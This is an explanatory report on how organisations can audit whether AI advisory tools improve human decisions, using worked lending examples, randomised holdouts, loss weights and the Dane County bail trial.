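# Auditing Whether AI Advice Improves Decisions Inside Organisations

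## What an audit of AI advice has to measure

An advisory tool is an AI system that gives a recommendation, score or analysis to a person who makes the final decision. Lenders use such tools to sort loan applications, hospitals to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, courts to estimate whether an arrestee will miss a hearing, and employers to rank job applicants. The tools range from formulas with ten inputs to large language models. An audit of AI advice examines how the advice affects people's decisions. It compares advised decisions, which people make when they can see the tool's output, to unadvised decisions, which they make without it.

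Several kinds of auditor might do this work, and banks have the most developed division of labour. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, validators evaluate whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Internal auditors check whether the bank's controls over its models are rigorous and effective, generally without repeating the validators' work. A bank may also bring in outside parties, and regulators supervise the whole process. Most of these people start by examining the tool, but the regulators note that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if staff misapply it.

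### Why an accurate tool may not help

Developers usually test a tool on past cases and report how often it was right. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that such tests measure the algorithm's own performance, not what happens once a person has it as an aid. The advice affects the patient or borrower only through what the decision-maker does with it. If a trial finds no benefit, the advice may still be good but delivered in an unhelpful way.

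Staff may ignore AI advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, participants who received advice predicted more accurately than a control group but significantly less accurately than the algorithm itself. Professionals can be just as hard to influence. In the field experiment behind *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), seeing a more or a less favourable score for the same applicant had little influence on admissions staff at a selective US institution. That is reassuring where the difference between two scores is an accident of modelling, but staff who are not influenced by scores cannot benefit from good ones either.

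The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's advice when it is wrong. Better tools may make this bias worse. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a person and a highly accurate tool can together perform worse than a person and a mediocre one. Dell'Acqua tested the model's predictions on 181 professional recruiters.

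Staff also do not need advice that tells them what they already know. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the timing of a sepsis prediction tool's alerts at four US health systems with when clinicians showed they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The median head start from a correct alert ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the sites. At Oregon Health & Science University the median was 3.4 hours, but about a quarter of the correct alerts gave no head start, even though accuracy figures count them as successes.

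### Three systems, and a lender

Suppose a lender uses an AI tool that processes each small business loan application and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer sees the recommendation, reads the file and decides. The lender could instead leave decisions to officers without the tool, or to the tool alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) sets out a comparison of these three arrangements as the basis for evaluating advice. Comparing officers with and without the tool shows whether the advice helps, and comparing advised officers with the tool alone shows whether the officers add anything to it.

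Suppose the lender receives 100 applications and someone knows whether each applicant would repay. A decision is right if the lender approves an applicant who would repay or refuses one who would not.

| Officer deciding alone | Tool's recommendation | Applications | Right decisions by officers who see the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 6 |
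| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **70 right in all** | **80 right in all** | **100** | **70** |

The tool is right 80 times, and the officers on their own are right 70 times. In 20 applications, the tool is right and the officer alone would have been wrong. The officers follow the tool in six of these and override it, meaning they depart from its recommendation, in the other 14. In another ten, the tool is wrong and the officer alone would have been right, but the officers follow the tool in six. The six gains and six losses cancel out, so the officers are still right 70 times. They would have been right 80 times if they had always followed the tool, and 90 times if they had followed it only when it was right.

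The tool's test results would not reveal this, and neither would the officers' rate of agreement with the tool, which rises from 70% without the advice to 82% with it. For the same reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or overall accuracy. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the officers over-rely in 16 applications, the six where they change a right decision to a wrong one and the ten where officer and tool are both wrong.

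But the officers would have made ten of those mistakes anyway. *From Text to Trust* (2025) accounts for this by computing a hypothetical over-reliance rate for participants who never saw the advice, which measures how often people agree with a wrong recommendation by coincidence. For the lender, that rate is ten out of 20 wrong recommendations, against 16 out of 20 once officers see them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where a person starts out right and changes to match wrong advice, which happened in six of the lender's cases. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) likewise compares the quality of the advice with that of the answer the person would have reached unaided. The narrower definition suits an audit better because it isolates the harm that the advice causes, but it requires the auditor to learn what the officer would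 have decided without the tool.

Studies comparing people alone, algorithms alone, and people working with algorithms have not produced a consistent ranking. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, ran a randomised experiment in car lending and found that an algorithm working alone earned 10.2% higher loan profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, found that loan evaluators working with an algorithm outperformed both the evaluators alone and the algorithm alone. They argue that this result depends on whether people disagree with the algorithm at the right moments.

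Ben-Michael and colleagues found a different result again when they analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether to release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The researchers randomised, case by case, whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on age and criminal history. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when it was hidden and about 75% when it was shown. Showing the recommendation did not detectably change the share of wrong decisions. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

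### What counts as a right decision

The table depends on knowing who would repay. In practice, an auditor has to choose a ground truth, the fact used to score each decision. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a lender in China's Zhejiang province that counts a loan as in default once any payment is more than ten days late, but eventually recovers the principal on nearly all of its loans. Late payment and lost principal are therefore different ground truths, and a tool could improve decisions as measured by one but not the other. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this as a general problem of proxies, recorded measures that stand in for the outcome decision-makers care about.

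The auditor also needs two counterfactuals: what the officer would have decided without the tool, and what would have happened to the applicant under the other decision. The second is often missing because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. If the officer refuses an applicant, no one learns whether that applicant would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds it wherever organisations screen people in or out. At the invented lender, an officer who refuses every doubtful applicant will have a very low default rate, but the figures will not show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

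The Zhejiang lender's case shows how much an analyst may have to assume. The company used officers alone from 2016 to 2020, AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers with AI after that. The three systems are hard to compare directly because the company hired different officers for the last phase, sought a broader range of customers and faced a new cap on interest rates. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what it would have made on the AI's recommended terms. The average was 13,153 yuan for the officers' decisions and 12,109 for the AI's. To calculate the second figure, they had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms, which were smaller loans at higher rates for shorter periods.

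The data contain no refused applications, because privacy rules bar the company from keeping them. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not matter, since officers rarely refuse what the AI approves, so the missing cases are ones that both rejected. That is a fair defence when comparing advised officers with the AI alone, but not when asking whether the advice improved the officers' decisions, because officers without the AI might have rightly approved some of those applicants.

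Even with every outcome known, the two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. A loss weight states the cost of one relative to the other. If *w* is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to approving a bad one, the loss from any of the three systems is:

loss = (share of applications where it approves a bad borrower) + *w* × (share where it refuses a good one)

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the same formula for bail. If the six corrected decisions in the table were all bad loans avoided and the six spoiled ones were all good borrowers refused, the advice has no net effect at *w* = 1. At *w* = 0.2, where a bad loan costs five times as much as a lost customer, the advice saves the equivalent of 4.8 bad loans per 100 applications. At *w* = 2, it costs the equivalent of six. The organisation should therefore settle the weight before anyone sees the results. The weight also mattered in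 the Dane County trial. In a lecture on that trial, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) showed that the judge alone was clearly preferable to the formula alone when unnecessary bail was given a high weight, and that the comparison was otherwise ambiguous.

This simplified scoring judges every decision by what would happen if the person were released or the loan approved, and ignores what would happen otherwise. Some arrestees might commit a crime whether or not the judge demands bail. Bail then prevents nothing, yet the scoring counts demanding it as correct. The simplification matters little for a lender, since nobody can default on a loan that was never made. It matters more for a doctor, because whether a treatment was right depends on how the patient would have fared both with it and without it.

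### Two meanings of bias

Bias can mean systematic error in one direction, such as when officers refuse too many applicants of every kind. This differs from noise, which is unwanted variation, such as when two officers decide differently on the same file. Bias can also mean error that falls more heavily on one group of people, which can occur without the first kind of bias. If the six good borrowers whom the officers wrongly refuse on the tool's advice all belong to one ethnic minority, the advised decisions are biased against that group even though overall accuracy is unchanged.

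Testing the tool for fairness will not settle this either, because the officers' own biases affect when they override it. *Man and machine* cites sentencing research in which race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a loan officer who refuses a loan despite a favourable but uncertain prediction. If such refusals are correlated with a protected characteristic, applicants from that group do worse than they would have under the tool alone. An auditor therefore has to compare advised and unadvised decisions within each group as well as overall.

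### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could have known at the time. If a loan officer approves a loan with a 3% chance of default and the borrower defaults, that doesn't make the approval a bad decision. People accept this in principle but find it hard to apply. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind described medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

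The students had all the information that the physician had, so the outcome should have made no difference. The researchers asked eight of them about this afterwards, and seven agreed. Four said the outcome had not influenced them, but the ratings of all four showed that it had.

Four more experiments ruled out other explanations. One replaced medicine with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision-maker could not have had hidden knowledge. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to turn down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at an average of 7.5 when the gamble paid off and −6.5 when it did not. In another, outcomes affected predictions of a physician's future competence. In the last, students became more willing to let a classmate choose for them after the classmate had won at cards and less willing after a loss, even in a version where the losing classmate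 had made the better choices. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one outcome per scenario, and found a large effect.

In an audit, a reviewer who knows that a loan went bad will tend to fault the officer for approving it, and may also fault the tool or the override. Baron and Hershey still accept that an outcome can be a fair clue when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that the outcomes of many similar decisions can correct mistaken beliefs about probabilities. If 90 of 1,000 loans with an estimated 3% chance of default went bad, that would be strong evidence that the estimate was wrong, whereas a single default would be almost no evidence either way.

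### What the decision itself allows

How much an auditor can learn therefore depends first on how often the decision recurs. The final sample in Chen and colleagues' study contained 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers in one year. A lender with that many loans can withhold the advice from a randomly chosen set of cases or staff, called a holdout, and compare decisions made with and without the advice to measure its effect. A board that asks an AI system whether to enter a new market makes that decision only once, so the auditor has no similar decisions to compare it with.

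The delay before the outcome also matters. A hospital learns within hours or days whether a patient had sepsis. Loan outcomes take months or years, and Chen and colleagues had to drop loans that had not yet ended. A new employee's value may take even longer to become clear, and by then the tool that recommended the hire may no longer be in use. An auditor who cannot wait has to rely on an earlier sign and show that it predicts the outcome.

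Finally, some outcomes can be observed only if a person chooses a particular option. An employer, for example, rarely finds out how a rejected candidate would have performed. A share that a fund manager declined to buy still has a price the next year, so an auditor can score the refusal as easily as a purchase. The invented lender's decisions are between these two in difficulty. Its officers decide many times a day and learn about repayment within a year or two, but only for the applicants they approve. The board's choice of market is harder to audit because it happens once, its results take years to appear, and no one sees how the other option would have turned out. The best evidence may therefore be a record of what the directors knew and expected when they made the choice.

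## Withholding the advice at random

The lender in the example handles enough applications to test its tool directly. It can hide the tool's recommendation on some of them, let chance choose which, and compare the results. This takes four steps:

1. The software computes a recommendation for every application, including those on which the officer will not see it.
2. A random draw places each application in the advised arm or in the unadvised arm, which is the holdout.
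3. The officer decides, and the lender stores the arm, the recommendation, the decision and the facts on file.
4. Once the loans have run their course, the lender adds whether each borrower repaid.

An officer makes the final decision in both arms, so an organisation can run a holdout even where the law forbids software from making the decision. Storing the hidden recommendations costs almost nothing, and it lets the auditor see where unadvised officers' decisions differ from the tool's recommendations.

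Scoring the decisions is the hard part, because the lender cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it puts 1,000 applications in each arm. Officers without the advice approve 700, of which 70 default. Officers with the advice approve 680, of which 54 default. The default rate on approved loans is 10% without the advice and 7.9% with it. That difference alone doesn't show that the advice improved decisions, since the advised officers also refused 20 more applicants, some of whom may have repaid.

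### Measuring the difference without either rate

Ben-Michael and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) show that random assignment avoids this problem. Let *x* be the unknown number of good borrowers whom the unadvised officers refused. Those officers approved 630 people who repaid, so their arm contained 630 + *x* good borrowers. Because applications were assigned at random, the other arm contained the same number, give or take sampling error. The advised officers approved 626 good borrowers, so they must have refused *x* + 4.

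| Per 1,000 applications | Unadvised | Advised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and defaulted (missed defaults) | 70 | 54 | −16 |
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 626 | −4 |
| Refused, would have repaid (wrongful refusals) | *x* | *x* + 4 | +4 |
| **All errors** | **70 + *x*** | **58 + *x*** | **−12** |

Without the advice, the officers refused 300 applications, so *x* could be anything from 0 to 300 and their error rate anything from 7% to 37%. The advised officers' error rate is 1.2 percentage points lower whatever the value of *x*, because *x* is in both rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference is made up of a 1.6-point fall in missed defaults and a 0.4-point rise in wrongful refusals.

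With a loss weight *w*, the general result is:

change in loss = (change in share approved and defaulting) − *w* × (change in share approved and repaying)

The lender can count both terms on the right. (The journal article reverses the sign in one step of the derivation, but the theorem is correct, as is the same step in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.) For the lender the change is −1.6 + 0.4*w* points, which is zero at *w* = 4. The advice therefore helps unless a wrongful refusal costs more than four times as much as a default. That would be unusual, since a refusal costs the profit on one loan and a default can cost most of the principal. A lender like the one in Zhejiang, which eventually recovers nearly all its principal, might come closer to that ratio.

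### What has to hold

The cancellation depends on the draw being random. If officers can ask to see the advice on files they find difficult, those files collect in the advised arm, and the two arms no longer contain the same share of good borrowers. Every kind of case also needs some chance of landing in either arm. If a lender always shows the advice on loans above a certain size, it can't measure how the advice affects decisions on those loans.

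The advice must also affect the outcome only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, meaning that the person being decided on does not know whether the decision-maker saw a recommendation. This assumption may not fully hold in courtrooms. PBS Wisconsin described a Dane County hearing where the court official called the case close and then said, in front of the arrestee, that they would follow the Public Safety Assessment. An arrestee who hears that a formula rated them a good risk might conceivably behave differently afterwards, although the effect is probably small.

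For a lender, the larger danger is that the advice changes the loan terms. If advised officers approve the same applicants but lend them less, repayment may improve because the loans are smaller. An auditor reading the table would wrongly attribute that improvement to better selection. The auditor can avoid this mistake by fixing the terms before the officer sees the advice, or by treating each combination of approval and terms as a separate decision, though the second method requires a more complex analysis.

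Finally, the advice on one case must not influence decisions on others. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only each person's first arrest, to make this more credible. A later trial in Utah randomised by defendant, so that someone arrested repeatedly stayed in the same arm. A lender can do likewise with returning applicants. It is harder to stop officers from learning. An officer who sees recommendations on half the files may work out what the tool tends to penalise and apply it to the other half. The arms then grow more alike, and the trial understates what the advice does. (How staff change with longer exposure is a wider problem than this one.)

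Randomising by officer instead of by case removes most of that leakage, but it makes the estimate less precise because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. The usual correction multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per officer and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same officer. With 100 cases per officer and a correlation of 0.01, the number of cases needed almost doubles.

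The auditor should also ask what officers in the holdout use instead. If some paste the file into a public chatbot, the trial partly compares the lender's tool with that chatbot. The lender may well care about that comparison, but it should state this in its report.

### How many cases it takes

Ben-Michael and colleagues reduce the calculation to one score per case. An approved loan that defaults scores 1, an approved loan that repays scores −*w*, and a refusal scores 0. The difference between the two arms' average scores equals the change in loss, so an auditor can use standard methods for comparing two averages.

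At *w* = 1 the lender's averages are −0.560 without the advice and −0.572 with it, and the variances of the scores are 0.386 and 0.353. The standard error of the difference is:

√((0.386 + 0.353) / 1,000) ≈ 0.027

That is 2.7 percentage points, on an estimated gain of 1.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 6.5 points to a loss of 4.1, so the lender has learned very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.2 points at the usual 5% significance level, it needs:

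(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.739 / 0.012² ≈ 40,000 cases per arm

A lender that decides 20,000 applications a year would need four years to collect them, and would then have to wait for the last loans to finish.

Most of this noise comes from the good borrowers. The arms contain equal shares of them only on average, and by chance one arm of 1,000 could easily have 20 more than the other, enough to hide a real difference of four. The lender could reduce the noise by comparing the arms only on missed defaults, which would take about 3,600 cases per arm. But a tool that persuaded officers to refuse everyone would then get a perfect result.

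A better way to reduce the number of cases needed is to use the lender's own loss weight. If a bad loan costs five times as much as a lost customer (*w* = 0.2), the noisy part of the score counts for less, and about 5,600 cases per arm are enough. This is another reason to settle the weight before the trial. A lender that cannot agree on one can instead report the weights at which the data favour using the advice, those at which they favour going without it, and those at which the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 cases per arm, the result is inconclusive at every weight.

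The lender can also reduce the number of cases it needs by using information already on file. The estimator that Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend predicts each decision and outcome from facts recorded before the draw, then uses the predictions to adjust for chance differences between the arms. If those facts explained half the variation in the score, the lender would need about 20,000 cases per arm instead of 40,000. An even split requires the fewest cases in total, but a smaller holdout can leave fewer cases without advice. Without the adjustment, a 10% holdout would require about 222,000 cases in total instead of 80,000, but only 22,000 would go without advice instead of 40,000.

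A gain of 1.2 points is worth having on a large loan book, but few lenders could detect it under equal weights. A holdout in a smaller organisation can still rule out large harms and large benefits, and it can show within weeks whether the advice changes decisions at all.

### Why the tool alone yields only a range

The same trial also gives the auditor some evidence about what would happen if the lender let the tool decide, but this evidence is less precise because no arm works that way. The auditor knows what the tool recommended on every application, but has no outcome for those where the tool recommended approval and the officer refused.

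Suppose that in the unadvised arm the tool and the officers disagree on 140 of 1,000 applications. The officers approved 60 that the tool would have refused. Because these loans were made, the lender can see that 15 defaulted and 45 were repaid, so the tool would have avoided 15 errors and made 45. The officers refused the other 80, which the tool would have approved. If all 80 would have repaid, the tool would have avoided 80 more errors. If all would have defaulted, it would have made 80 more. In total, the tool alone could make between 50 fewer and 110 more errors than the officers.

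More data of the same kind doesn't narrow that range, because the range doesn't come from sampling error. It narrows when officers refuse fewer applications that the tool would approve. Random assignment also helps, as Ben-Michael and colleagues show, because the lender observes some outcomes in each arm that it can't observe in the other. If the advice persuades officers to approve applications they would otherwise have refused, the lender learns whether those borrowers repay.

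A range can still answer the question if all of it lies on one side of zero. The calculation requires only a recommendation for each past case, so an auditor can apply it to any tool, including one built after the trial.

### The Dane County trial

The Dane County results given earlier come from interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation in 948 of them and did not see it in the other 943. Seeing it raised agreement with the formula by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the rise was probably not due to chance. Counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint show that decisions became harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. Where the formula recommended cash bail, the share of arrestees released on a signature bond fell from 57% to 48% when the judge saw the recommendation. Where it recommended a signature bond,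 the share required to post cash fell from 15% to 11%. Judges required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation, but seeing it changed which arrestees had to pay.

The researchers found no detectable change in accuracy, whether they counted new crimes, missed hearings or violent crimes, and found none within each sex and racial group they examined. Neither unnecessary cash bail nor releases that ended in misconduct changed significantly when measured separately.

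Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the arms were about the size of the invented lender's, and the same arithmetic gives a standard error of at least three points before any adjustment for the facts of the case. The interim data are good evidence against a large improvement, but an improvement of a point or two could easily have gone undetected.

The researchers also looked for cases in which the advice was worth showing. The best rule they found was to show it only when the scores for missed hearings and new crime were both fairly high and the formula had flagged a risk of violence. That rule would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the advice.

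The formula alone was harsher than the judge, and the ranges for this comparison were narrow enough to be useful. With new crime as the outcome, the judge was clearly preferable when an unnecessary demand for cash was given at least 1.78 times the weight of a release followed by a crime. The threshold was 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent crime. The formula was not clearly preferable at any weight between 0.01 and 100. With equal weights, the judge was clearly preferable on violent crime, and the other two comparisons were inconclusive.

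The team then tried a language model, Llama 3, on the same arrests. They told it that it was a judge in Dane County, described the two risks to balance, listed the inputs that the formula uses, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with reasons. No judge saw its answers. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, and in every group it would more often have demanded cash unnecessarily. This is weak evidence about today's language models, because Llama 3 dates from 2024, current models are far more capable, and the team gave it only a dozen facts about each person. But anyone with the case data can easily repeat the test with a newer model and compute the new range.

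### When the decision cannot change the outcome

The interim data covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported on all of them in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed them for two years. The advice again moved decisions modestly towards what the formula recommended. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the court had the score and 58% when it did not. 28% of advised cases and 27% of unadvised ones involved a new crime, a difference well within chance. The researchers also found no significant change in missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. In the advised half, the prosecution and defence lawyers also had the score, so the trial measured the effect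 of giving it to the court and the lawyers together.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call guesses. The formula may have separated risks poorly, since people with high scores for missing hearings missed them only slightly more often than people with low scores. Or cash bail may have done little to change behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If so, even perfect advice could hardly have reduced crime.

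An auditor relying on the error rates above could overlook the second explanation, because those rates can count cash bail as correct even when it prevents nothing. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) address this by considering what each person would do under both decisions. That gives four types of arrestee: those who would not reoffend either way, those who would reoffend either way, those whom cash bail would stop from reoffending, and those whom it would cause to reoffend. Nobody can tell which type a given person is, because the court makes only one decision about each.

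They get round this with two further assumptions. The first is that the value of a decision equals the value of what happens plus a separate amount for what would have happened otherwise. The calculation then requires only how often each outcome follows each decision, not the number of people of each type. The second is that, among cases that look alike on everything the judge could see, the choice between release and bail is unrelated to how the person would behave. If both hold, the trial gives a single estimate for each system, including the tool alone, instead of a range.

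The assumption about judges is strong, but it is unusually plausible in the Utah trial. The trial's 9,855 cases came from four counties where judges made the first bail decision from an electronic file, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same files, including the arresting officers' sworn statements, and used an open language model to turn the text into variables they could adjust for. A lender whose officers interview applicants could not claim that its records contain everything the officers saw. Imai and colleagues also show that when there are two options, comparing advised with unadvised decisions still requires only the random draw.

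### Before launch, and where advice cannot be withheld

Before staff see any recommendations, an organisation can use silent running, in which the tool processes live cases with its output hidden and staff decide as usual. This gives the auditor the rate at which the tool and staff disagree, the range for the tool alone, and the error rates needed to plan the size of a trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues did something close to this when they scored Llama 3 on past arrests.

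The rate of disagreement is particularly useful because it limits what the advice can achieve. Advice that matches what an officer already planned to do will rarely change the decision. If the tool and the officers disagree on 140 applications per 1,000, the advice has room to help or harm, but if they disagree on only five, the lender can skip the trial. Silent running cannot show which disagreements the officers would resolve in the tool's favour, so it does not replace the holdout.

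Sometimes the organisation cannot hide the advice case by case. The supplier may have built it into the screen, or staff may refuse to work with a tool that comes and goes. The organisation can then randomise access by branch, ward or team. If everyone is to have the tool eventually, it can randomise the order in which they get it, which is called a stepped wedge design. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial in Wales that used this design to introduce general practices to a score for patients' risk of emergency hospital admission. Randomising by branch reduces precision even more than randomising by officer, because a lender has fewer branches than officers.

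If everyone already has access, the organisation can randomise encouragement. It might remind a random half of its officers to open the advice panel, or place the panel one click closer for them. Suppose those officers then open it on 70% of files instead of 40%. Any difference in decision quality between the halves comes from the extra 30% of files, as long as the encouragement affects decisions only by getting officers to open the panel. Dividing the difference by 0.3 gives the effect of the advice on those files. This design needs a much larger sample. If the advice lowers errors by 1.2 points where officers read it, the two halves differ by only 0.36 points, and the trial needs almost 450,000 cases per arm instead of 40,000. It also can't measure the effect on officers who always open the panel or never do. Encouragement is better suited to measuring whether advice changes decisions than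 whether it improves them.

### The objection to withholding

Many managers and clinicians will object that if the advice is good, it is wrong to keep it from someone who could benefit. Chislett and colleagues, whose main concern is holdouts kept for retraining models, set out this objection in detail. A doctor with access to an accurate risk score has a duty to consider it. A patient in the holdout loses that help for the benefit of others, usually without having agreed to it. Asking for consent respects the patient's choice, but people who volunteer differ from those who don't, which undermines the comparison. Randomising by hospital lets each doctor treat every patient alike, but standards then differ between hospitals.

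Chislett and colleagues illustrate the objection with two tools. The first is a Scottish score that estimates a person's risk of emergency admission over the next year. They consider withholding it defensible because a general practitioner without the score still knows the patient, has the same treatments available, and has months in which to act. The second is the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its prediction for hospital patients every 15 minutes. They would regard a holdout there as a gross violation of research ethics, because a patient may die if a warning is missed and the patients are too ill to consent.

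The usual reply is that experts do not yet know whether the advice helps, a state called equipoise, so neither group is knowingly put at a disadvantage. Chislett and colleagues accept this only for a tool's first deployment. Once the organisation has shown that the advice improves outcomes, equipoise no longer holds, and if it has shown that the advice makes no difference, there is no reason to keep the tool.

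That is right, but it leaves more room for trials than it may seem to, because organisations rarely show either. Even a correct sepsis alert may come too late to give clinicians new information, as some did at the US hospitals described earlier, and false alerts take up attention that other patients need. A hospital can't know whether such an alert saves lives until someone tests it. Withholding it at random could still endanger patients, so a hospital would do better to test when and how the alert appears, or to stagger its introduction by ward, than to silence it for individual patients.

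James Greiner, whose laboratory at Harvard ran the Dane County trial, argued in Harvard Law Today's *transforming law into a science* that courts should follow medicine in relying on randomised trials instead of anecdote and personal experience. An organisation that gives everyone an untested tool is also experimenting on people, but learns nothing from it. In Dane County, the researchers detected no harm to those who went without the score. Nobody could have known that beforehand, and the trial might instead have shown that the score itself did harm.

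Dane County also shows how hard it is to wait for results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 3, 2020 the county would supply the score for every eligible defendant in custody. The final report, which found no benefit, came out four years later. An organisation that plans a holdout should decide at the start how long to keep it and what result would end it early. If outcomes take years to measure, it should not extend the tool to every case merely because enrolment has finished.

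## How staff and data change once the tool is in use

The lender's trial treated the effect of the advice as a single number. But officers who have used a tool for a year may respond to it differently from officers in their first month. They may have learned which recommendations to distrust, stopped reading files closely because the tool is usually right, or grown tired of its warnings and begun to ignore them. The mix of applicants also changes over time. A gain in the first month is therefore weak evidence that the tool will still improve decisions a year later.

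### Four effects of repeated advice

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that help an auditor tell these changes apart. Suppose the lender could observe four groups of similar officers in month 12:

| Officers' history with the tool | Right decisions in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had the advice | 70% |
| Seeing the advice for the first time | 74% |
| Have had the advice all year | 68% |
| Had the advice all year and have just lost it | 67% |

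The effects are differences between these groups:

- The global effect compares officers who have always had the advice with officers who never had it: 68 − 70 = −2 points.
- The immediate effect compares officers seeing the advice for the first time with officers who never had it: 74 − 70 = +4 points.
- The habituation effect compares officers who have always had the advice with officers seeing it for the first time: 68 − 74 = −6 points.
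- The skilling effect compares officers who have just lost the advice with officers who never had it: 67 − 70 = −3 points.

The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the first-time officers' 74% appears in both and cancels out. Here, a 4-point gain and a 6-point loss add up to a 2-point loss.

The lender can use the global effect to decide whether to keep the tool as it is, and the two parts to work out how to improve it. If advice does harm at first but officers improve with practice, Wang and Baiocchi recommend training sessions before anyone uses the tool on real cases. If an early gain fades, as it does here, they suggest refresher training or showing the advice only where it is most likely to help. They also recommend interviewing staff, because the lender can't tell from the numbers whether its officers have come to rely on the tool too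 much or to ignore it.

The tool's immediate effect can change over the year. If officers who first use the tool in month 12 gain less from it than officers who first used it in month 1, repeated exposure can't be the cause, since neither group had used it before. The applicants may have changed, or officers may have become better at deciding alone.

### When the unadvised cases change too

Few organisations have all four groups. A lender that hides the advice on a random selection of cases has one group of officers, who see the advice on only some cases. They decide 68% of cases correctly with the advice and 67% without it. The audit reports a gain of 1 point, although the officers would be 2 points better if the lender had never bought the tool. The random draw worked as intended, but the officers' unadvised decisions no longer show how they would decide if they had never used the tool.

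This example assumes that officers who see the advice on some files change as much as officers who see it on all of them. If they instead change in proportion to the share of files with advice, *p*, the measured gain is 4 − 3*p* points, which is 2.5 points when half the files carry advice and 1.3 when nine in ten do. No value of *p* would show the true loss of 2 points. When officers apply what they have learned from the tool to their unadvised files, as described earlier, the comparison instead understates the tool's benefit.

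The design of a trial can also affect how willing staff are to follow the advice. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a risk score on only half of cases may disregard it on all of them. The lender's officers disagree with the tool on 140 of every 1,000 applications. Suppose they would follow its advice in 40% of those disagreements if they saw it on half their files, and in 60% if they saw it on every file. In a trial where every officer sees the advice on half their files, it would change 56 decisions per 1,000 advised applications. In a trial where half the officers see it on every file, it would change 84. The second figure is a better guide to what would happen if the lender gave everyone the tool.

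Raji and Liu also model two reasons why staff might become less responsive. Staff may have time to act on only so many warnings, or they may lose trust as they see the tool make mistakes. If time is the limit, a trial that shows half the warnings overstates the effect of showing them all. The number of warnings and mistakes depends on choices made before the trial, such as the version of the tool and the level of risk that triggers a warning. A lender should therefore test the tool with the settings it plans to keep.

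Raji and Liu simulated these behaviours using data from the Dane County bail trial, in which one judge saw the score only on even-numbered cases. In one simulation, two judges each saw the score half the time. In another, one judge always saw it and the other never did. The estimated effect on decisions differed between the two simulations by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results depend on the assumed behaviour, so they are evidence of how misleading a trial could be rather than of how judges act.

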